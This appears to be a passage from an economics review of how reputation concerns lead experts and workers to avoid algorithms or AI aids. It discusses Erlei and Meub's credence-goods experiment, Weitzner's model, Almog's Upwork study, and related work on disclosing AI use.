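The minority of experts who expected a refusal to look good behaved much as Erlei and Meub predicted. With 15 rounds ahead, none of the high types in this group rented the aid in round 11, while all of the low types did. With one round ahead, 50% of the high types and 58% of the low types rented it. Among experts who expected renting to look good, high types rented almost as often as low types. On this evidence, the separation between types came almost entirely from the few experts who expected a refusal to look good.

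This is the best support for the mechanism, but it comes from very few experts. If 80% of the 75 experts in the repeated condition expected renting to look good, at most 15 held the opposite view, high and low types together. Erlei and Meub advise caution about these subgroups. Experts also stated their beliefs after playing, so some may have chosen answers that justified what they had done. A rate near 50% is also weak evidence of strategic randomising, because confused experts who guessed would produce it too. In the one-shot condition as a whole, 75% of experts rented the aid.

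### Does the horizon explain the difference?

Erlei and Meub test the two gaps separately. The gap is clear with 15 rounds to play (p < 0.001) but could be due to chance with one round (p = 0.20). These results do not show that the two gaps differ, because that requires testing them against each other.

The following calculations use the counts in the table above and are not in the paper. The gap is 25 percentage points larger in the repeated condition than in the one-shot condition, with a standard error of about 15 points (z ≈ 1.65, p ≈ 0.10, 95% confidence interval about −5 to 55 points). Comparing odds instead of percentages gives p ≈ 0.08. Both calculations treat experts as independent, although the three in each group had played ten rounds together.

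The difference is in the predicted direction and may well be large, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The size of the difference also depends on which rounds are counted. Erlei and Meub estimate that the gap averaged over all 15 rounds is 18 points in the repeated condition, not far from their estimate of 12 for the one-shot condition.

Besides the number of rounds, the conditions also differed in the stakes and in whether experts could change their minds. An expert with 15 rounds ahead could decline once to see what happened and rent the aid later, while an expert with one round had a single decision at four times the usual stakes. A larger experiment could give experts in both conditions one irreversible choice and vary only how many rounds of clients followed it.

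The evidence that high types decline the aid in repeated play is much stronger than the evidence that repetition causes them to decline it.

### Other reputational reasons to avoid algorithms

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model. A worker predicts which of two outcomes will occur after seeing an algorithm's forecast, which his manager also sees. A skilled worker predicts better than the algorithm and an unskilled one worse, so the unskilled worker should follow it. But if he always did, only skilled workers would override the algorithm, so a single override would prove skill and unskilled workers would override it too. Weitzner shows that efficient use of the algorithm is therefore never an equilibrium.

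In the only informative equilibrium, skilled workers always report their own view, and unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm when they disagree with it. Suppose unskilled workers are right 60% of the time, the algorithm 80% and skilled workers 90%, with both types of worker equally common. Unskilled workers then override about 55% of the forecasts they disagree with, which lowers their accuracy to 69%, from the 80% they would get by always following the algorithm. Average accuracy across both types is 79.5%, slightly worse than using the algorithm alone.

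This is the partial copying that appeared when schools offered too little education. Overriding the algorithm is risky for an unskilled worker, because he is more likely to be wrong and the manager will see the outcome, but one outcome is not enough to deter him completely. A more accurate algorithm makes him follow it more often. Hiding its forecast from the manager might have the same effect, because the manager could then judge workers only on whether they were right. In Weitzner's model, the manager's opinion always affects the worker's later pay. The model explains why a reputation can discourage the use of an algorithm, but does not compare long and short horizons.

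Field evidence confirms that people use an algorithm less when others can see them use it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 freelancers on the online labour platform Upwork sorted blurred images into categories. They first gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation of an AI system that was right 85% of the time, and could switch to it. An evaluator's scores affected who would get a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched.

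| | Evaluator sees accuracy only | Evaluator also sees switching |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI's recommendation | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers became less accurate when the evaluator could see their reliance on the AI, although they knew the evaluator had been told to pick whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI. In Almog's model, a worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, κ. If she expects a penalty for relying on the AI, she switches only when her confidence is below κ − λ, where λ is the accuracy she will give up to avoid the penalty. That expectation was realistic, because when workers later rated one another, with their own pay depending on a partner's accuracy, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

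Almog also told a third group that the evaluator knew all candidates had strong records on the platform. This made no difference to how much workers avoided the AI. Almog compares the reassurance to repeated dealings with the same evaluator, but it is a weak substitute. It described all candidates alike, so it could not help an able worker stand out, and the evaluator had no experience of any individual's work. Every worker also hoped for a second job, so the experiment varied what the evaluator saw but not the prospect of future work.

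Workers also feared something different from what Erlei and Meub's high types had to fear. Almog let them choose a trait for their employer to praise in public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the feedback would also show how much they had relied on the AI. They seem to have worried more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking unskilled or lazy.

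Clients in Erlei and Meub's market could see who had rented the aid, but outside the laboratory they often have to take the expert's word for it. According to *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), stating that one has not used AI is a costly signal, but observers may suspect the statement is false. They have good reason to suspect this if nobody can check, since the statement is then as easy to make as the promises that Posner contrasted with gifts.

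A lasting record can make this problem worse. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a paper on how freelancers disclose their use of AI, points out that public reviews and platform scores strongly affect their chances of future work. Freelancers who expect clients to mark down AI-assisted work therefore have more reason to hide their use of AI. A longer future may lead able experts to give up a helpful tool when its use is visible, but it may lead experts of any ability to keep the tool and conceal it when its use can be hidden.

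### Reputation in other credence-goods experiments

The evidence that reputation works in markets of this kind is mixed. In 2011 Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published a large laboratory study that varied whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds. Recognising sellers had little effect, while making sellers liable for insufficient treatment had a large one. The sellers always diagnosed correctly, so their records could reveal only how honest they were.

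Schniter, Tracy and Zíka (2021), in *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets*, added the possibility of mistaken diagnoses. According to Erlei and Meub's summary, this changed neither experts' honesty nor clients' trust, even though dishonest experts could pass off deliberate undertreatment as an error, and reputation still made the market more efficient. In the first ten rounds of Erlei and Meub's own experiment, a client whose treatment had failed was about 38 percentage points more likely to change experts in the next round. Unnecessary major treatments had little or no effect on switching, since clients could not recognise them.

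These findings suggest that clients use reputation mainly to punish visible failures. This protects them from the worst results but identifies skill slowly, because even a high type fails one visit in ten.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) compares experimental markets in which the experts and clients are humans, large language models or a mix of the two. All of the games are one-shot, so differences between these markets cannot come from experts protecting a reputation.

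Erlei and Meub's comparison combines the effect of repetition with the effect of clients recognising experts. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two. Four AI experts compete for four AI clients, either once or for 16 rounds. The 16-round game has two versions, and clients can recognise the experts they have dealt with in only one of them. Comparing these versions isolates the effect of recognition. Comparing the anonymous version with the single round shows the effect of repetition when no expert can build a reputation.
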